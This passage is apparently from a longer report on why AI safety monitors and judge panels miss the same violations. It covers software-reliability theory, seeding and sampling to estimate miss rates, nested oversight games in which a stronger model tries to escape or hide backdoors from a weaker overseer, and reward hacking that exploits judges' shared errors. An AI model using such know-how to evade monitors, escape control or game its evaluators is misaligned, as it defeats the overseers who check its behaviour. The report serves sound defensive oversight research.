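The first term on the right is the answer under independence, so the excess is the variance of the difficulty. The excess disappears only if every input is equally hard. They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If we choose the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

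The same thing can happen with monitors. Suppose 20 of the 100 violations are well disguised, and any monitor of this kind misses each of them 70% of the time. The other 80 are clumsy, and a monitor misses each of those 7.5% of the time. On average, a single monitor misses 14 disguised violations and 6 clumsy ones, or 20 in total. Two monitors both miss 49% of the disguised ones and about 0.6% of the clumsy ones, so about 10 violations escape. A correlation of 0.4 produces roughly the same result, even though the two monitors' errors on any given record are unrelated.

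The effect can be large when the required failure rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs that fail on average 2 times in 10,000 would have to vote to get the system's failure probability below one in a billion. The answer was 5 assuming independence, but 17 with a modest spread of difficulty. They had little data and chose a spread that seemed plausible to them, so the 17 only illustrates how wrong the independence assumption can be.

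For AI oversight, this means an evaluator can't establish that two teams' errors are statistically independent by showing that the teams worked separately. Separate teams avoid copying each other's mistakes, but both are still more likely to miss a violation that is hard for anyone to detect.

### Choosing checks that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let the teams use different methods, each with its own difficulty for every input. The probability that both versions fail together then differs from the value under independence by the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the versions fail together less often than they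 would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the laboratory's second monitor reads network traffic logs instead of transcripts. Fifty of the violations look innocent in the transcripts, and the transcript monitor misses 35% of these while the log monitor misses 5%. The other fifty leave little trace in the logs, and the rates are reversed. Each monitor still misses 20 violations in 100, but both miss a given violation with probability 0.35 × 0.05, so fewer than 2 in 100 escape both monitors.

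Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this reasoning to ways of finding faults, which is closer to what an AI overseer does. They proved that repeating a method always leaves more faults than if the rounds were independent, unless every fault is equally hard to find. The faults that survive one round tend to be the ones the method is bad at finding. They also proved that if two rounds of one method are as good as two rounds of another, one round of each is better than two rounds of either.

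The data came from an experiment on railway signalling software. Students searched two programs, each planted with eight faults taken from real mistakes at signalling contractors. After some exclusions, the data covered 27 students who had read the code and 36 who had tested what it did. Some faults were hard for only one group. In the second program, 15% of the code readers missed one particular fault, compared with 94% of the testers.

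For that program, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two code readers would leave 25.3% of the faults unfound and two testers 32.9%, but one of each would leave only 17.9%. The expected figure for the mixed pair under independence was 21.7%. In the first program, the mixed pair would leave 19.9%, slightly more than the 19.4% expected under independence but still less than either matched pair. The students didn't work in pairs, so these figures are calculated from individual results, and each program had only eight faults. Still, the experiment suggests that adding a different method can help even when the overlap is not negative.

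However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that if one method is much stronger, using it twice may find more than using each method once, even if their difficulties are negatively correlated. Different methods can also become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each program version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A company that retrains its monitor on everything the laboratory's monitor catches could face the same trade-off.

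### How many independent checks a panel is worth

With more than two checks, a common summary is the effective number, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If k judgements all have the same variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent judgements has variance v/n. Setting these equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

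Two monitors with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.4 independent ones, and ten are worth 2.2. Adding monitors can never raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.5. Real panels can have this problem. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a mean correlation of 0.391 and were worth 2.18 independent judges. The ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51.

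The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error. It doesn't determine how many violations get past every monitor, because monitors with the same pairwise correlation can behave very differently as a group. In the example with 20 disguised violations, ten monitors would jointly miss an average of only 0.6, because at least one of them usually catches even a disguised violation. Suppose instead that 9 violations are invisible to every monitor and each monitor misses the other 91 about 12% of the time. One monitor still misses about 20 and two still jointly miss about 10, but ten monitors, or even a thousand, would jointly miss 9. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all the ways in which programs fail together.

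So far a violation has counted as caught if any monitor flags it, but a company that wants fewer false alarms might require a majority instead. With the disguised and clumsy violations, three monitors voting by majority would miss about 17 violations, which is only slightly better than one monitor. A very large panel would miss 20, because most of its members would miss each disguised violation and outvote the rest. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in programs that vote. If more than half of all programs would fail on some inputs, adding versions can eventually make the system less reliable.

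### What rereading, sampling and planting can reveal

An evaluator rarely knows the miss rates at the start, so it has to estimate them. Suppose the company's monitor flagged 1,000 records, of which 80 contained violations, and the reviewer wrongly dismissed 8 of those 80. The evaluator has time to read 300 records and reads them without mistakes.

If the evaluator reperforms the reviewer's work on 300 of the flagged records, chosen at random, there is a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 8 wrong dismissals. Reperformance is just as good at exposing a monitor that wasn't running. The evaluator can rerun the monitor on 50 random records and compare the results with the company's logs. If the monitor had been off for a tenth of the records, the sample would almost certainly include one it never scanned.

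But if the evaluator draws the 300 records from the 99,000 that the monitor didn't flag, the chance of finding even one of the 20 missed violations is

1 − (1 − 20/99,000)^300 ≈ 6%

So 94% of the time the sample would be clean. A clean sample would let the evaluator say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged records contain violations, which could still be nearly 1,000 records. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the evaluator would have to read almost 14,000 records. Rerunning the monitor would take less work, but it would mostly miss the same violations again.

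Evaluators have a better chance of finding a missed violation if they sample where violations are more likely. If 15 of the 20 missed violations were in the 2,000 unflagged records where an agent had internet access, a random sample of 300 of those records would have a 91% chance of including at least one violation. The result would apply only to those 2,000 records, and the evaluator would need a reason to look there that didn't depend on the monitor.

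Seeding, or planting known violations among the records, lets an evaluator estimate the monitor's catch rate even when real violations are rare. Suppose the evaluator plants 60 violations and the monitor flags 48. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 68% to 89%. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, so that the company has confirmed 80 real violations, the evaluator can estimate the total by dividing 80 by the catch rate. The best estimate is 100, with an interval from about 90 to 118, so the monitor probably missed between 10 and 38. With 250 planted violations, the margin of error on the catch rate would shrink to about five percentage points either way.

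This works only if the seeds resemble the real violations. If the evaluator plants only clumsy break-ins, the monitor will catch about 92% of them, and the evaluator will conclude that the monitor missed 6 or 7 real violations when it missed 20. Planting more seeds would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Taking seeds from real incidents, as the railway experimenters did, helps, but the evaluator can use only incidents that somebody has already caught.

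An evaluator can also use seeds to measure overlap by running both monitors on them. Of 60 seeds, two independent monitors with 20% miss rates would both miss 2.4 on average, and two with the same miss rates but a correlation of 0.4 between their misses would both miss 6.2. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, so measuring the overlap takes hundreds of seeds.

### When a re-test is worth its cost

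An overseer can now decide between accepting a finding and testing again. A simple rule is to re-test if

missed faults × share of them the re-test would find × harm avoided per fault found > cost of the re-test

Suppose that finding a missed violation avoids $50,000 of harm on average and a re-test costs $200,000. If the company's monitor missed 20 violations, an independent second monitor would find 16 of them and avoid $800,000 of harm. A monitor with a correlation of 0.4 would avoid $480,000, still well above the cost of the re-test. One with a correlation of 0.9 would avoid only $80,000, so the evaluator should look for a different tool or spend the money elsewhere. If seeding had shown that the company's monitor misses only 2% of violations, fewer than two would remain, and accepting the company's count would be reasonable whichever second monitor was available.

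Any assessment of a second monitor has to count its false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 records, someone has about 1,000 more records to read. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) includes false alarms in its calculation for pairs of safety systems, such as two systems that can each shut down a nuclear reactor. The extra system makes it less likely that the reactor keeps running when it should be shut down, but it also adds needless shutdowns, and the designer has to decide whether the reduced risk justifies them.

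The number of missed faults is the hardest input to obtain. Overseers should estimate it by seeding or sampling, because those who use the company's low count instead will nearly always conclude that no re-test is necessary. The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. An evaluator pays for the re-test but bears little of the harm from a missed break-in, so evaluators who consider only their own budgets will re-test too little. For violations that could kill people, almost any useful re-test passes the rule, so the overseer mainly has to decide which method would find the most.

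### When one layer may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is safe. They had in mind arrangements like the one at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

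Let pA be the probability that the complex system, A, fails when needed, and let pB be the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. Then the probability that both fail when needed is at most pA × pB.

If B is perfect, the pair can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which it fails whenever A does. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, and knowing it doesn't help us predict whether A will fail on a given occasion. So, once we know pA and pB, we can multiply them. We couldn't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems, because a failure of A suggests that the occasion was hard, and B is likelier to fail on hard occasions too.

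Suppose the AI company also blocks its agents from connecting to outside systems, and an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the block has a hole. The monitor misses 20% of break-ins, so the chance that a random break-in gets past both is at most 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. This figure is an average over a 95% chance that nothing gets through and a 5% chance that as many as 20 break-ins in 100 could. The argument requires a check that might be perfect. A monitor built on a language model couldn't replace the block, because a single missed violation in a test would show that the monitor is imperfect.

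Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and a mistake that affects both systems could undermine both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common cause makes both systems fail, such as a misunderstanding of what they are supposed to do. With pA at 1 in 1,000, pB at 1 in 100 and C at 1 in 100,000, the probability of failure is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving either system further would soon make little difference.

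A passenger jet flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a common-cause failure of this sort. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The two main fuel computers had faults, and the one in charge could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise a low-fuel warning, but another computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms.

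When people can state only their confidence in each estimate, the paper's rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If we are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, we can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" layer.

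### When more good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that adding a second argument for a safety claim can leave a rational person less confident in the claim than before, even if that argument supports it when taken alone. Safety systems differ in this respect, because adding a second system that can shut a reactor down can't make a necessary shutdown less likely.

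Littlewood and Wright studied the claim that a system fails less than once per 1,000 uses. One argument for the claim is that the system has passed thousands of tests without a failure. This depends on a reliable way to judge whether each test result was correct. The other argument is that someone has verified that the program meets its specification, which depends on the specification being right. An engineer who misunderstood the requirements could get both the specification and the test judgements wrong. Littlewood and Wright built a probability model of these relationships and calculated how confident someone should be in the claim, given different starting beliefs.

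In a favourable case, either argument alone left 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a useful gain, although multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. With other starting beliefs, verification alone gave 67.018% confidence, and adding 19,921 tests without a failure raised it to 67.025%.

In a third case, 10,006 successful tests raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%. Verification alone would have raised it to 96.6%. But when the program passed both the tests and verification, confidence fell to 96.7%.

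The expert's starting beliefs explain this result. The imagined expert was almost sure that the specification was right, but thought there was only about a 1% chance that a program written to a correct specification had no faults. Verification against a correct specification would almost always expose a fault, so the expert expected the program to fail. Littlewood and Wright also assumed that any program would pass if the specification was wrong. A pass therefore raised the expert's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification was wrong, the test judgements probably were too, so this added doubt removed much of the benefit of the tests.

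Littlewood and Wright found the third case by searching numerically for odd results, and some of its starting beliefs are extreme. They leave open whether real experts would ever hold them. They also simplified the arguments heavily and made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which may have exaggerated the effect. But the logic is sound and doesn't depend on software verification. If a company reports that its monitor found no violations and raised no false alarms in 100,000 records, an evaluator should seriously consider that the monitor may not have been working.

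It also matters for the written safety arguments that AI companies produce. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that high confidence would be very hard to reach in an argument about AI misuse for cyberattacks, partly because it requires judgements about uncertain future outcomes. That argument's conclusion holds only if every claim is true, so ten independent claims, each 95% certain, would give only 60% confidence in the whole. The paper suggests that several diverse sub-arguments for the same claim might give more confidence. But if a company's tests and an outsider's tests both use the company's definition of a serious violation, a mistake in that definition could undermine both.

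### Chains in which each overseer vouches for a stronger one

Some researchers hope to oversee very capable AI systems through a chain. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks a still stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would work. Every step in the chain has to succeed, whereas when two monitors read the same records, one can catch what the other missed.

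Each step is a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, the scores that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues rate models separately on general ability and on skill in each role. They model skill as a line that stays flat up to some minimum general ability, then rises, then levels off. To get from the starting Guard to a much stronger target in n steps, they divide the gap in general ability into n equal parts and multiply together the Guards' chances of winning at each step.

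More steps make each game easier for the Guard but create more chances to fail. Suppose the target is 400 points stronger in general ability, and every point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched, one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, the Guard wins each game 24% of the time but wins both only 6% of the time. If overseeing is the easier job, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%, so two is best. Engels and colleagues found more generally that nesting helps when the game favours the Guard, and that a single step is best when it favours the Houdini.

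They then measured the ratings by having language models play four games. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a hidden enemy through discussion. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for deliberately hidden malfunctions in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. As general ability rose, Guards improved faster than Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, more capable Houdinis were more likely to write malfunctions that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

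With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so its rate is close to chance. All four rates fall as the gap grows. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps.

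These are poor odds for anyone relying on such a chain, but the percentages are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the odds for whole chains. They assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, and they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, as a rough measure of general ability. The Houdinis deceived because their instructions told them to, and pretending to escape in a story told by another model is very different from actually escaping. The planted malfunctions were often obvious to humans. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, so the ratings may not hold for current ones.

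Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors either compound or shrink. As with joint misses, the probability that two steps both succeed is the product of their success rates plus a covariance. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chain is more reliable than the product suggests, although the same kind of correlation makes a second monitor less useful. In the two-step example with a 58% success rate, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and the chain would also succeed 76% of the time if the steps were perfectly correlated.

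A greater danger is that a step succeeds only partly. Engels and colleagues count each game as won or lost, and a model that loses to its Guard becomes a fully trusted Guard in the next game. A real check might remove most of a model's bad behaviour and leave some unnoticed. That model would then oversee a stronger one, and its rating would overstate how well it does so, because the rating comes from games in which it was trying its best to catch the Houdini.

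## Experiments on whether separate checkers miss the same faults

Overseers can calculate how many faults will get past two checks if they know how much the checks' misses overlap, but they need experiments to find out how large the overlap usually is. The best-known experiment is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programmers came from two universities and didn't communicate with each other, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test inputs and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so they rejected the assumption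 of independence.

People with similar training tend to misread the same instructions, and later work traced many shared faults to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. AI models that write programs also share faults. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used 23 AI models to produce 48 versions of the original program. Many versions failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In a second study, Nogueira and colleagues used twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

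The experiments therefore show that the versions' failures were not independent, but they do not show that a second version is useless. They also suggest that overseers should look for shared misses wherever the definition of a violation is vague.

### Panels of AI judges

Several recent studies have tested AI models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people.

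The models were wrong on an average of 32% of the pairs. With the panel's average correlation of 0.39, two typical models would both be wrong on about 19% of the pairs, compared with 11% if their errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. In 29 of those cases, they all chose the same wrong answer. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent.

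Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) held a similar vote among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each vote was right.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two sentences are related | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
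| The same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations is likelier | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |

On every task, the panel did about as well as its best member or worse. The researchers knew which member was best only because they already had the answers. An overseer would have to test each monitor on seeded faults to find the best one, which may be a better use of the budget than adding a tenth monitor.

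More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, except for one unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another. Rewording the question made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, though, because errors were just as correlated on the chatbot answers, which had fixed correct choices. A more serious limit is that the judges only chose from short lists of answers, and errors might overlap more or less when models read long transcripts of an agent's work.

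On the Colombian questions, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote gave the two weakest models, which were wrong on more than 40% of the questions, as much weight as the best. But weak models alone can't explain the vote's score. The last figure in the table is a rough estimate of what the same 15 models would have scored by voting if their errors had been independent, and it is well above the actual score.

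Faulty questions explain some of the overlap, and they can make checkers appear to share a blind spot. A few questions depended on a document the models hadn't received, or on a court ruling issued after their training. One answer option gave two different percentages for the same figure. All 15 models missed the same five questions, but Manrique and colleagues judge that one of these needed a missing document, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested legal doctrine.

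At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't help a lawyer who can't tell which model is right, but an overseer can send a human reviewer any record on which monitors disagree. On Kohli's first task, reviewers would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and they still would not have seen the 29 on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer.

### Which models make the same mistakes

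Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested on a much larger scale whether an evaluator could avoid overlap by choosing a monitor from a different company. They used the answers that 349 models gave to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to about 14,000 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 people's résumés suited 30 jobs.

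For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong, so it can't replace the correlation in the formula for joint misses. It is most relevant to an overseer who treats two matching answers as confirmation.

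On the first leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. On the second, the increase for models from the same developer was only 2 points. After accounting for these factors, Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models were still more alike.

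Choosing a different supplier is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An evaluator has to measure the overlap between two models and repeat the measurement when either one changes.

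Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Their similarity measure adjusts for accuracy, since two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer. According to Ghanem's summary, models' errors became more alike as capability rose, and models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them.

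Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by treating its answers as the answer key. The judge gave weaker models scores that were too high, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. This inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. The judge also underrated models stronger than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were mistaken. A company that uses its newest model to grade its older ones could therefore report inflated scores in good faith.

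Stronger models can let fewer faults through even when their errors are more similar. The monitors in the running example, with 20% miss rates and a correlation of 0.4, both miss about 10 violations in 100. Two stronger monitors, with 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.7, both miss only about 7. But the second stronger monitor catches fewer than 3 violations that the first missed, while the second weaker monitor catches almost 10. The case for adding another similar monitor therefore gets weaker as monitors improve.

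### When a company has optimised against the panel

Agreement between judges is least informative when a company has already used those judges to train or select the system. Suppose three AI judges score answers out of 10, and all three score confident-sounding answers 2 points too high. A plain answer that deserves 6 gets 6 from each judge, and a confident answer that deserves 5 gets 7 from each. A company that keeps the highest-scoring answer will keep the worse one, and the judges' agreement won't reveal the mistake.

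Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, model a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error shared by all the judges and an error specific to that judge. Disagreement among the judges reflects only the specific errors, and averaging the scores reduces those errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

They proved that nobody can detect the judges' common error from their scores alone. If an answer's true quality rose by some amount and the common error fell by the same amount, every score would stay the same, so the scores can't distinguish a good answer from one that all the judges overrate. Telling the two apart requires comparing the scores with outside evidence about quality.

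The problem gets worse the harder a company searches. If it generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the panel will overrate the winner on average by at most

√(2 × variance of the panel's average error × ln K)

This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a question, and it assumes that very large errors are rare. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. For nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 1.5 points when the company picks from 10 answers and 2.1 points when it picks from 100. With nine independent judges, the limits would be 0.7 and 1.0. Even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.4 would lower the 2.1-point limit only to 1.9.

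Afrin and Shihab also ran small tests with real models. In the main test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each school maths problem, and panels drawn from five judges chose among them. The full panel chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges, and overrated its choices less. No method of weighting the judges was clearly better than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so these results are little evidence of how well a panel would judge a strong system's answers.

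An evaluator should ask whether the company used its monitors' verdicts to train its agents or choose between versions of them. If it did, a clean result from those monitors is much weaker evidence, and so is a clean result from a laboratory's monitor that makes similar errors. Even seeded faults could be misleading, because the company would have removed the kinds of violation its monitors detect, and the remaining ones would be harder to catch than seeds copied from ordinary incidents. The evaluator would need evidence the company didn't optimise against, such as a separate record of network traffic.

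### Measuring competence task by task

A checker whose errors are independent of other checkers' errors may still be useless, as a coin toss would be. The overseer also has to know whether a checker can do the particular job, and a model's general reputation is a poor guide to that.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

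The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only just better than chance. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

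The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. The researchers' own estimated agreement before the discussions was only 53%. One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both have judged better with more time. The results are still evidence about quick judgements, and they are a good reason not to let these models decide alone which safety proposals deserve funding.

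Models do much better on a similar-sounding task. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments to solve a set problem, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time for experiments, though the uncertainty ranges from a slight advantage to a more than fourfold one. The two tests didn't compare the same models, but they suggest that skill at running experiments doesn't guarantee skill at judging which research is worth doing.

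A model's performance also depends on the form of the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions on Colombian law right, but its written answers averaged only 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and no model did noticeably better. Manrique and colleagues scored the two formats differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, models that ranked high on one format mostly ranked high on the other, so a multiple-choice test can help an evaluator choose between monitors, but it doesn't show how reliable the chosen one will be. A monitor's high score on short questions about hacking is therefore not good evidence that it will be reliable on transcripts hundreds of pages long.

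### Pairing people with machines

Companies often have people and AI models check the same system, partly in the hope that they will miss different things. Ghanem argues that this hope is reasonable, because a person and a language model learn from different material, in different ways and for different purposes. He points out that small changes to an input can reliably fool AI classifiers but affect people much less, and only when people have very little time to look.

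One objection is that people share blind spots too. Programmers read the same textbooks, and people wrote all 27 of the programs that failed together in 1986. Ghanem replies that the important question is whether a human checker makes the same mistakes as the machine it is paired with, and two people can have very similar blind spots that differ from the machine's. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how much the mistakes of people and machines overlap. Language models learn largely from human writing, and Ghanem cites research showing that coding models reproduce the insecure habits found in public code. A programmer and a model could both pass a dangerous line because both have seen it often.

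Kohli's data offer some indirect evidence that the cases that are hard for models are often different from those that are hard for people. On 179 of the first 1,000 sentence pairs, at least 80% of people gave the same answer, so a person chosen at random would have been right on at least 80% of them. The nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges on those pairs, so they shared errors even where most people found the answer clear. Across all 1,000 pairs, the models tended to disagree more when people did, but the rank correlation was only 0.30.

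Kohli also estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate for people comes from drawing answers at random from a pool, so it doesn't measure how much particular people's errors overlap. The comparison also favours people because their majority answer counts as correct. If most people misread a sentence, a model that read it correctly would be marked wrong. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models would do better.

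Evaluators could measure the overlap themselves. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which two parties fail together by the rate expected if their failures were independent. He applies this ratio to a program's author and its checker, but it works equally well for two checkers. Suppose an evaluator seeds 250 violations and the company's monitor misses 50. A human reviewer reads all 250 records without seeing the monitor's verdicts and misses 40, including 15 that the monitor also missed. If their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 8, so the ratio is about 1.9. For two monitors that each miss 20% of violations, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, the ratio would be 2.6. On those figures, the reviewer and the monitor would overlap less than the two monitors, but the evaluator still couldn't treat the reviewer and the monitor as independent.

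Ordinary software can also provide a second check, in place of a person or a language model. For example, it can compare an agent's network connections with a list of permitted addresses, without relying on a learned sense of what looks normal. Ghanem prefers such tools wherever they exist, but notes that each covers only the faults its designers anticipated. An address checker would miss an agent that misused a permitted connection. It would also miss a wrong address that the company had put on the list, because someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

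### Different evidence or different checkers

Two checkers can also look at different evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested AI monitors that approve payments. A rule requiring approvals from monitors with at least two different sources of evidence wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at equal safety. However, the rule requiring different sources failed a planned worst-case test.

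Varying the evidence protects against different problems than varying the checker. If an agent's transcript leaves out a break-in, every monitor that reads only the transcript will miss it, whichever company built the monitor. If the same model reads both the transcript and the network logs, the logs may show the break-in, but the model may not recognise it. An evaluator who already has a good monitor on the transcripts and can add only one more should usually put it on the logs, after using seeded faults to check that it can recognise a break-in there.

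## Experiments on whether a second reviewer checks less carefully after a first

Knight and Leveson's programmers and Kohli's AI judges worked without seeing one another's answers. In AI oversight, the second reviewer often knows what the first one concluded. This can weaken the second check, because the reviewer may lean towards the earlier verdict or put in less effort knowing that someone else has already checked the case or soon will.

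Many hospitals, for example, require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them. If the first nurse says the syringe holds five milligrams, the second may read the label expecting to see five. Even if the first nurse stays silent, the second may only glance at the label because she knows a careful colleague prepared the dose. Silence helps with the biased expectation but not with the reduced effort, so an overseer needs to know which problem it has.

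### Radiologists who see a machine's verdict

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

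| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

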